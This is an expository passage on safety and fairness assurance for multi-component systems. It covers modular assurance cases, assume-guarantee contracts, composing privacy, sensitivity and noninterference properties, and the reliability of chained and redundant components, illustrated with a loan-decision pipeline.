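When several companies supply the components, the assurance cases for those components can serve as modules. Adler and Klaes proposed this for autonomous machinery in 2022, as part of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. In their example, a component reports whether a worker is in a certain area, and its supplier guarantees that the report is correct if certain assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions concern the component's inputs, and the manufacturer can support them with guarantees from the suppliers of those inputs. Other assumptions restrict how customers may use the machine. An infrared camera can detect a worker only if the worker's body heat is visible, so the customer may have to limit what workers wear.

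A supplier of document readers might similarly guarantee 98% accuracy on well-lit photographs of printed payslips. The lender can't control how applicants light their photographs, so it needs a step that rejects poor ones and asks for replacements. The lender may also lose creditworthy applicants who give up at this step, and its own assurance case has to cover that loss.

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) of the Norwegian company DNV report that they first tried to write a single assurance case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. This proved impractical because the argument needed too many nodes and complex dependencies, and because the companies involved did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other.

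They started again from contracts. A contract is a pair K = (A, G), where G is a guarantee about a component's behaviour and A is a set of assumptions about its surroundings. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever everything in A holds. Refinements specify how the contracts depend on each other. On the ferry, one component guarantees predictions of where obstacles will be, and the planning component assumes that it receives them. The assurance case has one module for each contract and one for each refinement, and assessors ask a different question about each:

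- For a contract, could the guarantee fail even if all the assumptions are true?
- For a refinement, could a guarantee be true while the assumption that depends on it is false?

The question about refinements would expose the problem with weekly payslips. The risk score's assumption that the figure is a monthly income is false, even though the reader's guarantee that the figure matches the payslip holds. If the map includes the connection, this gap would have its own module, where an assessor is more likely to notice it.

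McGeorge and Glomsrud also warn against combining the components' uncertainties in the argument itself. A model of the system should calculate their joint effect, and the argument should justify trusting the result. In the lender's case, the sum that gives 5% is a small model of this kind, and it is wrong if weekly payslips add refusals that it doesn't include. McGeorge and Glomsrud found that building a case from small modules made it simpler than dividing up a large case, but they judged this from experience, without measurements to support it.

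### Dividing by component or by hazard

Most of the lender's case follows the components. An author can instead divide a case by hazard, a situation in which the system could cause harm. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network on a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, and another is that they respond to a fire that does not exist. To control the first hazard, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images of the area. To control the second, it must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Whether the system meets the three-hour limit depends on when the satellite passes overhead as well as on the network, so testing the network alone could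 not show that it does.

For the lender, the hazards might include refusing a creditworthy applicant, granting a loan that someone can't afford and treating one group worse than another. Dividing the case by hazard follows each harm across components, but the document reader appears under all three hazards, so replacing it means revising all three branches. Component modules are also easier to assign to teams and suppliers than hazard-based ones. A hazard-based case needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Habli and colleagues support that claim with a separate argument about how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list.

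Authors can also divide an assurance case by stage of development. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) starts with requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then covers six factors borrowed from manufacturing within these stages: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This checklist can reveal missing evidence, such as training records for reviewers, but it does not show how an error in one component affects the next.

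The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. Whether a component's behaviour is safe depends on what surrounds it, so parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who build on Leveson's work, describe robotaxis that interfered with emergency services. A robotaxi might protect its passengers and nearby road users and still block a fire engine, a danger that can be seen only by considering the city's emergency response as a whole. On this view, managing risk is a problem of control, which means setting limits on the system's behaviour and ensuring it stays within them. The weekly payslips support Leveson's argument, because no component broke its specification and making each one more reliable would not have helped.

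Kelly had already accepted part of this argument in 2001, writing that joining the arguments for individual parts would not alone give a complete case. But Kelly also thought a modular case could address the whole system, since some modules can cover combinations of parts and their interactions.

A more complete approach is to start from the system's hazards and assign requirements to each part. Suppose the hazard is that the lender refuses someone because of an incorrect income figure. The document reader must then record the pay period with the amount, the risk-scoring step must reject any amount without a period, and the decision rule must refer applicants whose payslips and bank statements disagree. An author who started with the document reader would have little reason to think of the requirement on the decision rule, since the document reader can meet its specification without it.

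This answers the objection to arguing only from the parts, but the argument still needs a side-claim that the requirements together control the hazard. Someone also has to identify the hazard first. McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest using STPA, a method associated with Leveson, to map which part has authority over which. They warn that failures arising from interactions would otherwise be very hard to find. Modular cases are therefore compatible with Leveson's view of safety, as long as analysts study the whole system before setting requirements for its parts.

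### The BIG argument

The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument of Habli and colleagues combines several kinds of division in layers of GSN modules. The top layer is an ethical argument based on the principles of justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting human autonomy, which are supported by a module on transparency. The next layer contains a safety argument that each system is sufficiently safe both within and outside its defined operating context. This layer starts from hazards and develops increasingly detailed requirements. The lowest layer contains arguments that individual AI models meet the requirements assigned to them.

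The lowest layer separates models built for one purpose, such as a risk score trained on loan records, from general-purpose models, such as large language models. If the lender adapts a language model to read payslips, the assurance case module for that task can draw on the developer's general safety argument. But the module also needs evidence of how accurately the model reads payslips, including how often it misses a digit, because the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities don't measure this.

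Fairness comes mainly under justice, where the top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are equitably distributed among everyone affected. The subclaims include that no group bears only risks and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The lender would have to find out who its wrongly refused applicants are, since the pipeline harms them and gives them no loan.

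The BIG argument is a template, so a lender has to supply the requirements and evidence for its own system. This is hardest in the ethical layer, where Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning principles into concrete requirements.

### Arguing that a decision is fair

More detailed templates exist for fairness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* provides one for digital mental health tools, with four branches under the top claim:

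- Bias mitigation covers how the team identified, evaluated and reduced biases. The methods should be transparent enough for stakeholders to judge whether the team dealt with the right ones.
- Non-exclusion covers people whom the tool shuts out or leaves with an inferior service.
- Non-discrimination covers legally protected groups and other disadvantaged people. The team also has to explain its choice of any statistical measures.
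- Equitable impact covers whether the tool benefits its users, with priority for those who need the most support, and whether the benefits last.

The Institute's account of these branches includes no claim about the effect of combining several steps. A lender could complete all four branches for its risk score and never examine the route from application to outcome. The non-exclusion branch comes closest to covering this, because it would lead the lender to ask who ends up in a slower or worse process. The Institute presents the template as a starting point for discussion with stakeholders, not as a checklist, so a team can add the missing claim.

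In *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Hauer, Adler and Zweig adapt a method from software development in which the people involved describe example situations and turn them into tests that the system must pass. For fairness, these people should include lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and members of groups that might suffer discrimination. Together they collect situations that people might perceive as unfair, choose statistics that would detect them and set thresholds. One test might change the gender on real job applications and check whether the results change. Errors affecting a small minority barely change an overall average, so they may also need two thresholds for the same statistic, one for a realistic mix of applicants and one for a sample with equal numbers from each group.

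The assurance case then argues that a system which passes these tests is "fair enough" for its purpose. It includes subclaims that the group chose the measures properly and has no newer measures to consider. In the paper's hiring example, "fair enough" means fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. This is a weak standard, since an employer could treat people unfairly and still meet it if those people rarely sue.

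Hauer and colleagues insist that the whole social process around an algorithm must be fair, not just the algorithm. An employer who followed this advice and tested the process from end to end could detect unfairness that arises from combining steps. But their template has no claim about how the results of separate tests combine. Suppose an employer requires women's pass rate at each step to be at least 90% of men's, and tests a CV screen and an interview separately. If women's pass rate is exactly 90% of men's at both steps, both steps meet the requirement, but women who apply are hired at only 81% of the men's rate.

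With either template, the employer should therefore add a claim about the chosen statistic for the whole process, from everyone who applied to those who got the job. If the employer tests only the separate steps, it also needs a side-claim that the limits for those steps are strict enough to keep the overall result within its limit. For example, guaranteeing 90% over two steps with equal limits would require about 95% at each step.

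## Properties that carry over when interfaces are specified

Some properties carry over from the steps of a decision to the whole decision if every step has an interface contract, with assumptions and guarantees like those McGeorge and Glomsrud wrote for their ferry. Contracts also allow a short proof about the whole system, which an assessor can check by reading the contracts.

### The assume-guarantee rule

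Suppose component 1 guarantees G₁ whenever assumption A₁ holds, component 2 guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds, and the output of component 1 is the input of component 2. If G₁ implies A₂, the chain guarantees G₂ whenever A₁ holds. The proof takes four steps:

1. Assume that A₁ holds.
2. Then G₁ holds, because component 1 satisfies its contract.
3. Then A₂ holds, because G₁ implies it.
4. Then G₂ holds, because component 2 satisfies its contract.

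The chain now has its own contract, with assumption A₁ and guarantee G₂, so it can serve as a single component in a longer chain. If a component has several inputs, the guarantees of everything that feeds it must together imply its assumption.

The weekly payslips caused trouble in step 3 because the document reader and the risk score used different pay periods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning that the contracts depend on. An assessor has to compare units and definitions as well as the wording of the two contracts.

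### Components that depend on each other

The proof goes through the components from first to last, so it doesn't work when they form a loop. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two programs. One repeatedly sets a variable c to the value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0.

One program repeatedly copies d into c, another copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is. We can correctly conclude that both variables stay at 0. The programs also guarantee that c will eventually equal 1 if d eventually does, and the reverse. The same reasoning would imply that both variables eventually reach 1, but they never do, because the programs only copy zeros to each other.

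The difference is that "always 0" can become false only at a particular moment, so one program would have to break its guarantee first, while its own assumption still held, and its contract rules this out. "Eventually 1" can fail without any such moment. Abadi and Merz, in *An Abstract Account of Composition*, describe how to turn the argument about which program fails first into a proof by induction. The proof requires a stronger kind of contract, in which a guarantee outlasts its assumption if the assumption ever fails. Letting each component rely on the other's guarantee is unsound without such a contract or some other way to avoid the circular reasoning.

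A lender could have the same problem if its fraud team closes a file only after the reviewer decides, and the reviewer decides only after the fraud team closes the file. Each will finish if the other does, but neither can go first, so the applicant waits forever. The lender can break the loop by requiring the reviewer to decide within five days, whether or not the fraud team has closed the file.

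### The loan pipeline with contracts

Suppose the lender requires an income of at least £2,000 a month. The document reader's contract assumes that the upload is one of the listed document types, such as a printed monthly payslip, and guarantees a monthly income within 5% of the true figure. The decision rule assumes an error of at most 5% and guarantees that it never approves anyone who earns less than £2,000 and never refuses anyone for low income who earns £2,000 or more.

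The decision rule can meet this guarantee only by referring borderline cases to staff. If the extracted income is £2,100 or more, the true income must be at least £2,000, and the applicant passes. If the extracted income is below £1,900, the true income must be below £2,000, and the rule refuses the application. Staff decide the cases in between. The reader's guarantee implies the decision rule's assumption, so the income test gives no wrong approval or refusal as long as applicants upload listed documents.

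Then a delivery driver uploads an earnings summary from an app. The reader extracts £2,400, the total before the app's fees, although the driver keeps only £1,700. The decision rule passes the driver on income. Neither component has broken its contract, because the reader's guarantee doesn't cover unlisted documents and the decision rule's doesn't cover errors above 5%. The proof fails at step 1, but an audit that checked only whether each component met its contract would find no fault.

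The lender could test the reader on earnings summaries and add them to the list if the reader does well. The lender could also add a step that recognises document types and refers unlisted ones to staff. That step also needs a contract, because it may mistake an earnings summary for a payslip.

### Guarantees that hold with a probability

No learned document reader will be within 5% every time. Suppose one is within 5% for 98% of applications with listed documents, and the decision rule always satisfies its contract. Then the income test gives no wrong approval or refusal in at least 98% of these applications. This conclusion is weaker than the earlier one because it gives no guarantee to any particular applicant. The 98% figure also depends on the mix of applications, so assumption A₁ has to cover that mix as well as the types of document.

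If the decision rule can also fail, the lender has to subtract both failure rates from 100%. When the components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For 98% and 99%, this is 97%, because the failures affect at most 2% and 1% of applications, and so at most 3% together, however they overlap. Multiplying the probabilities gives 97.02%, but this is valid only if the components fail independently.

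*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) gave an early theory of probabilistic contracts, intended for analysing reliability module by module. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 in a tool for verifying vehicles and robots. It calculates confidence separately. If engineers are 99.9% confident in each of two bounds, and gathered the evidence for them independently, they can be 99.8% confident that both are right.

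### Where contracts for learned components come from

A programmer can write a contract for a decision rule before writing the code. A neural network learns from examples, usually without a specification, so someone has to find a contract for it after training. Most of the work on this problem concerns vehicles and aircraft that use neural networks to interpret camera images. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems and identified choosing suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge.

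Engineers can derive the contract from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers left the network out of their model and let its estimates take any value. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates would avoid them.

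The result is called the weakest assumption because it allows every network that would keep the system safe. In the simplest version, this assumption about the network's estimates had 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and the aircraft.

A network can satisfy the weakest assumption and still make mistakes. With the plane far to one side and at a large angle, three of the nine possible estimates were safe, including two wrong ones. The weakest assumption for the lender's income test also permits errors. The extracted income must be at least £1,900 if the true income is £2,000 or more, and below £2,100 otherwise. Reading £6,400 as £3,200 satisfies this assumption, although the error is 50%. The same mistake could distort the risk score, which needs its own contract with the reader.

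Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they proposed checking its estimates while the plane is moving. They tested this in a probabilistic model of the system, using error rates from 11,108 images. The model was safe with the monitor in place, but the probability that the network would violate the assumption approached 1 as the run grew longer. A monitor like this is useful only if the system has a safe fallback when it intervenes. The lender can send the application to a member of staff, but a moving aircraft may have fewer options.

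Another approach is to measure how wrong the network can be. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats each estimate as the true value plus an error, so a safety argument needs only a bound on that error. The document reader's 5% is a contract of this kind.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a more general version called a perception contract, which specifies a set of possible estimates for each true state of the world. The network's estimates must always fall within that set (conformance), and the system must remain safe for every estimate in the set (correctness). Earlier researchers had proved correctness for particular systems but could check conformance only against data.

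Miao and colleagues applied this idea in reverse to a simulated car that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Given the network's estimate, their method works out which true states are possible and chooses an action for the riskiest one. It prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not always match the network. The failures therefore probably came from the unproved half of the contract.

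Average accuracy can also hide conditions in which a network does badly. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the plane's angle correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When they modelled the network's errors separately for each kind of lighting, the probability of straying too far from the centre line after a good starting position was at most 3% over two bright periods and 55% over two dark ones. A single model that pooled all the images gave 31%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

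*CUBICS* (2026) defines a contract for each situation in which a learned component operates and combines these contracts into an overall guarantee for that component. In the lender's case, the driver's earnings summary is a difficult input for the document reader, as a dark image is for a vision component. A contract for each document type would show where the document reader is weak, which a single accuracy figure for all uploads would not. *CUBICS* evaluates only individual components and leaves combining contracts across several components for future work.

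Vin and colleagues combined contracts across components in a simulated emergency braking system that uses the median reading of three distance sensors. In their example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, because it cannot lie outside the range between their readings.

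A proof therefore covered the 35% of situations that met both manufacturers' conditions, and the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Eight hours of testing the whole system supported a guarantee of only 91.55%. The higher figure depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true, which the researchers assumed. A lender could similarly rely on a supplier's guarantee for printed payslips and have its clerks check other documents, but it would want evidence for that guarantee.

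Proofs of this kind used to take significant time to write, as when Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand. For a drone example of similar complexity, the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

### GraphFlow

In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) apply the assume-guarantee rule to office and clinical workflows. GraphFlow is a product of their company, MedFlow. Users draw a workflow as a diagram, and the software executes it. A step can have a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For every arrow from one step to the next, the earlier step's postcondition must imply the later step's precondition.

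In the design, a proof checker confirms all this before a workflow enters a shared library. This "verified core" accepts only workflows that have no loops and run one step at a time, so circular dependencies cannot arise. Workflows with loops or retries can still run, but without the proof.

GraphFlow's main theorem is that if a workflow's precondition holds and the workflow finishes, its postcondition holds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the workflow finishes, and it assumes that every action is deterministic and satisfies its own contract. GraphFlow doesn't prove that AI models, people or external systems satisfy their contracts. It places them in separate lanes of the diagram, records their results and treats their contracts as assumptions, which the software can check during a run.

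In the loan pipeline, the lender could prove that the decision rule satisfies its contract, but would have to assume that the document reader and the human review satisfy theirs. A check during the run could reject an income that has no pay period. The software has no other record of the true income, so the check could not verify that the figure was within 5% of it, and the payslip misread as £320 would pass.

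Morris and colleagues report a pilot at three clinical sites from January to December 2025. The workflow offered patients cognitive screening and arranged further tests for those who needed them. There were 8,728 patients enrolled, with one run each; 8,473 runs (97.08%) finished and 255 ended in an error. The pilot used an early prototype without the verified core, so these results are not evidence that the proofs improve reliability.

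The paper also gives 97.08% as the success rate for creating an order in the electronic health record. The two figures match because the pilot counted a run as complete if its first such order succeeded. Later steps, including clinicians' actions and follow-up orders, took place but did not count. The figure therefore measures how often one call to an outside system succeeded, and the share of patients who got through the whole care pathway correctly is unknown.

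The average also combines sites with very different success rates. The rate was 98.96% at the telemedicine practice that supplied most of the runs, 100% at a family practice with only 102 runs, and 88.90% at a clinic within a larger organisation. Common causes of failure were missing permissions to place orders and duplicated or deleted patient records. Morris and colleagues conclude that failures tend to come from outside systems rather than from the workflow's own logic. The pilot is weak evidence for this because the only step it measured was a call to an outside system.

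### Privacy losses and sensitivity bounds

Some properties are quantities that differ between the whole system and its parts, such as privacy loss in differential privacy. A release of data has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). Suppose two releases have losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ and use independent random noise. The probability of any pair of results then changes by a factor of at most exp(ε₁) × exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂), so the two releases together have a privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂.

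If a lender publishes default statistics every week with a differential privacy loss of 0.1, including one person's record can change the probability of any week's result by a factor of at most about 1.11. After 52 weeks, the total loss can reach 5.2 and the factor about 181, which gives little protection to someone whose record is in the data all year. A later step adds no privacy loss if it uses only the published statistics and not the original records.

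The noise added to each figure must be independent. Suppose the lender publishes the number of refused applicants twice, leaving one particular person out of the second count, and adds the same random number to both. Anyone can subtract one figure from the other and learn whether that person was refused, even though either figure alone could have been adequately private.

Sensitivity bounds multiply along a chain. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if a change in its input never changes its output by more than L times as much, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|. If f has constant L and its output goes into a function g with constant M, then

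|g(f(x)) − g(f(y))| ≤ M × |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M × L × |x − y|.

Suppose a £1 change in income changes the risk score by at most 0.02 points, and a one-point change in the score changes the interest rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. A £100 error in income can then change the rate by at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percentage points. If income also reaches the pricing step by another route, such as an affordability calculation, the lender has to multiply the limits along each route and add the results.

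The bounds for f and g must use the same measure of difference for the intermediate value, and the bound for g must hold for every value that f can produce. The combined bound can also be very loose. Ten steps that each at most double a difference have a combined bound of 1,024 times the original difference, even if no real input comes close to it.

A sharp cutoff has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in the risk score can turn an approval into a refusal. The lender can therefore bound the effect of an income error on the interest rate, but not on a yes-or-no decision with a fixed cutoff. This also matters for individual fairness, which limits how much the probability of each outcome can change with the input.

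### Properties that compare executions

An assessor can check some properties by looking at one execution at a time. "No application with an unresolved fraud flag is approved" is an example, because a single approved application with such a flag disproves it. The assume-guarantee rule suits these properties because every execution of the pipeline includes an execution of each component, so whatever is true of all executions of a component remains true when the component is part of the pipeline.

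Other properties involve more than one execution. Noninterference, for example, requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, so an assessor has to compare two executions with the same public inputs and different secrets. The lender might want this so that applicants can't tell from what they see online whether they are under investigation for fraud.

Noninterference carries over along a chain if every component's public outputs depend only on its public inputs. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the first component produces the same public outputs in both, so the next component receives the same public inputs, and so on down the chain. Each connection must also have the right label, because the argument fails if one component treats a message as secret and the next treats it as public.

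A weaker version allows randomness and requires only that the secret inputs not affect the probability of any public output. This version can fail when components exchange secret messages. Let s be 1 if an applicant is under investigation and 0 if not. The fraud system picks a random bit a and secretly sends it to the review system, which picks its own random bit b and secretly sends it back. The fraud system then shows the applicant whether s + a + b is odd or even, and the review system shows whether a + b is odd or even, so the applicant can work out s by comparing the two.

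Each system is safe alone, because its own random bit makes "odd" and "even" equally likely whatever secrets it receives. But the applicant can compare the two results, and if they differ, s is 1, which means the applicant is under investigation.

This happens because connecting the systems removes some of their possible executions. When the fraud system shows "even", s could be 1 with a + b odd, or 0 with a + b even. Once the review system shows "odd", only s = 1 remains possible. A statement that is true of every execution stays true when some executions are removed, but a secret can be revealed if the alternative execution that kept it hidden is among those removed.

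The random bits are a contrived example, but processing times can leak information in a similar way. Suppose an online account shows how long an application took in total, and a message from the review team shows how long the review took. Anyone who sees both times and knows how long the other steps usually take can estimate how long the fraud team spent.

Fairness properties compare people or groups, so a proof that each decision followed the lending policy does not show that the policy is fair. Any fairness claim needs a composition rule for the comparison it makes.

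### Combining fairness and explanation techniques

Developers also combine techniques that each aim to improve one property of a model, such as fairness or the quality of its explanations. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested nine combinations on seven datasets, including records of credit, mortgages and criminal reoffending. The fairness techniques corrected the training data, the training process or the finished model's predictions. Each combination ended with LIME, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers were also interested in privacy and resistance to attack but did not test them.

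Adding more fairness techniques did not reliably make a model fairer. The measure was the selection-rate ratio, which is 1 when both groups receive the favourable prediction equally often. Some models started below 0.6 and came close to 1 after a correction to the training data. A further correction then often made them substantially unfair to the group they had originally favoured. When the ratio was still below 0.8 after the training data was corrected, changing the most uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group helped every time, but also correcting the training process did not always help.

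The explanations became less faithful with more fairness techniques, meaning that the inputs LIME rated as important were a poorer match for the inputs that affected the model's performance. This is early evidence, because the researchers generated explanations for only ten people in each dataset. They found no combination that was best in general, and the results depended heavily on the model and the data.

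The overcorrections resemble failures caused by a missing interface contract. A technique that shifts predictions towards the disadvantaged group is useful when the model it receives is biased against that group, but harmful when an earlier step has already removed the bias. A developer could make the assumption that bias remains explicit by measuring the ratio after each correction and applying the next one only if the ratio is still too low.

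## Reliability of chained and duplicated components

When components meet their contracts only most of the time, as the document reader does at 98%, the lender has to work out how often the whole chain works and how much a second check would help. Engineers have standard formulas for both, which assume that components fail independently. This assumption has little effect on the result for a short chain of reliable steps, but a large effect for a pair of checkers.

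### The series rule

Suppose the document reader is correct on 98% of applications, the fraud check on 97%, the risk score on 95% and the decision rule on 99.9%. Correct here means correct for the input that the step received. If Cᵢ is the event that step i is correct, the probability that all four are correct is

P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × P(C₄ | C₁, C₂, C₃).

The second factor is the reliability of the fraud check on the applications that the document reader got right. This formula always holds, but few lenders will have measured the conditional probabilities. If the steps fail independently, success at one step makes no difference to the next, and the lender can use the ordinary reliabilities:

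0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.902.

This is the series rule, which assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, the lender can still calculate limits on the probability that all four steps are correct. Subtracting all four failure rates from 100%, as for a chain of two contracts, gives a lower limit of 89.9%. The upper limit is 95%, because the risk score alone fails on 5% of applications. The probability reaches that limit if the other steps fail only on applications where the risk score also fails.

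Long chains are much less reliable than their steps. Ten independent steps that are each correct 90% of the time are all correct only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each would have to be correct about 99% of the time. If the steps might not be independent, the probability that all ten are correct could be anything from 0 to 0.9, because the ten failure rates add up to 100%. This range is much wider than for a short chain.

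### Wrong values and right outcomes

The series rule gives the probability that every step is correct, but the outcome can be correct even when a step is wrong. For example, an applicant whose income of £6,400 is misread as £3,200 still passes the income test. If a quarter of misreadings put an applicant on the wrong side of a limit, a reader that misreads 2% of incomes causes wrong decisions on 0.5% of applications. The outcome can therefore be correct more than 95% of the time even if the risk score is correct less often than that.

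A harmless error may become harmful when another part of the system changes. If the lender raised the minimum income from £2,000 to £4,000, the same misreading would cause a wrongful refusal, although nobody had changed the reader.

The outcome can also be wrong when every step is correct, as with the weekly payslips. The series figure is therefore a lower limit on the outcome's reliability only if correct steps guarantee a correct outcome. The lender needs a separate claim about interactions to support that assumption.

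### Why a test score may not apply inside the pipeline

Each step receives only the cases that earlier steps pass on, and these may be harder than the cases in its test. Suppose staff decide 99% of easy applications correctly and 80% of difficult ones. In a test where 90% of applications are easy, they score 97%. But the decision rule settles most easy applications, so perhaps 60% of those it refers to staff are difficult. Staff then get only 88% right. If an update lets the rule settle even more easy cases, their score will fall further, although the pipeline as a whole may have improved.

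*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses the term operational profile for the distribution of inputs that a component receives in use. In a pipeline, a component's profile depends on the earlier steps, so its test results can go out of date when someone changes one of those steps.

Errors in earlier steps also affect later ones. The trial of the risk score used incomes typed in by clerks, but in live use some of the incomes have been misread by an earlier step.

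### Primary and propagated errors

In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in automated vehicles. A primary error arises in a module itself, as when a detector misses a car in a clear image. A propagated error comes from a faulty input, as when the detector misses the car because the image is noisy. The loan pipeline made a propagated error when it gave a high risk score to the applicant whose income the reader had recorded as £320.

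A vehicle's logs show when errors happened but not which kind they were. Pan and colleagues therefore model the rate at which a module makes errors at time t as

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σⱼ α exp(−β(t − tⱼ)).

Here λ₀ is a constant rate of primary errors, and the tⱼ are the times of earlier errors in the previous stage. Each of those errors immediately raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. If several modules feed into this one, each has its own α and β. Suppose the primary rate is 0.5 errors per second and recent upstream errors have added 0.3. The probability that an error at that moment is primary is 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 63%.

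The researchers tested the model on a simulated vehicle. One module detected objects in camera images, another detected them in laser scans, and a third combined the results to locate the objects. The researchers made the two detectors miss objects at rates based on published findings about bad weather, such as 60% for both in fog. Four scenarios had constant weather, and three had two 50-second spells of snow, rain or fog. They ran each 200-second scenario thirty times.

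Pan and colleagues fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. It did about as well as three standard models that ignore error propagation when the weather was constant, and clearly better when the weather changed. But in the changeable weather, the last 20 seconds were always bad, compared with only 80 of the first 180, so a model with a constant error rate would tend to predict too few errors. The result supports keeping track of upstream errors, but they have not yet tried the model on data from real vehicles.

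The fading effect applies to a vehicle, which receives a new image many times a second, but a misread income stays in the applicant's file until someone corrects it. However, the lender can separate the two kinds of error directly by entering the correct income and rerunning the application. If 40 of 100 wrongful refusals disappear, the misread income caused them, and a better risk score would not be the obvious remedy. The other 60 involve a primary error in some later step.

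### Two checkers

Suppose the lender adds two checks for misread incomes. One compares the extracted income with the bank statements, and the other uses a second language model to read the payslip again. Each misses 5% of misreadings. If they fail independently, the two checks together miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of misreadings.

If each misses a proportion p and their misses have correlation ρ, then

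P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both checkers miss a misreading is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 ≈ 2.6%, more than ten times the rate for independent checkers. Once the first checker has missed a misreading, the second misses it 53% of the time rather than 5%. With no assumption about dependence, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 5%. By contrast, the worst possible dependence lowered the reliability of the four-step chain only from 0.902 to 0.899.

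A second checker can also increase the share of sound applications wrongly stopped. If each checker wrongly stops 3% of them and either can stop an application alone, together they may stop up to 6%.

### Programs written independently

In the 1970s, engineers proposed protecting critical software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. The argument for this method, N-version programming, relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

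Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was correct on just over 99% of the cases.

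But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of these cases. Using programs from two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. In one shared fault, students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that the angle can also be zero.

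The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

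Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the probability is

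E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures are independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore raises the probability of joint failure above the first term.

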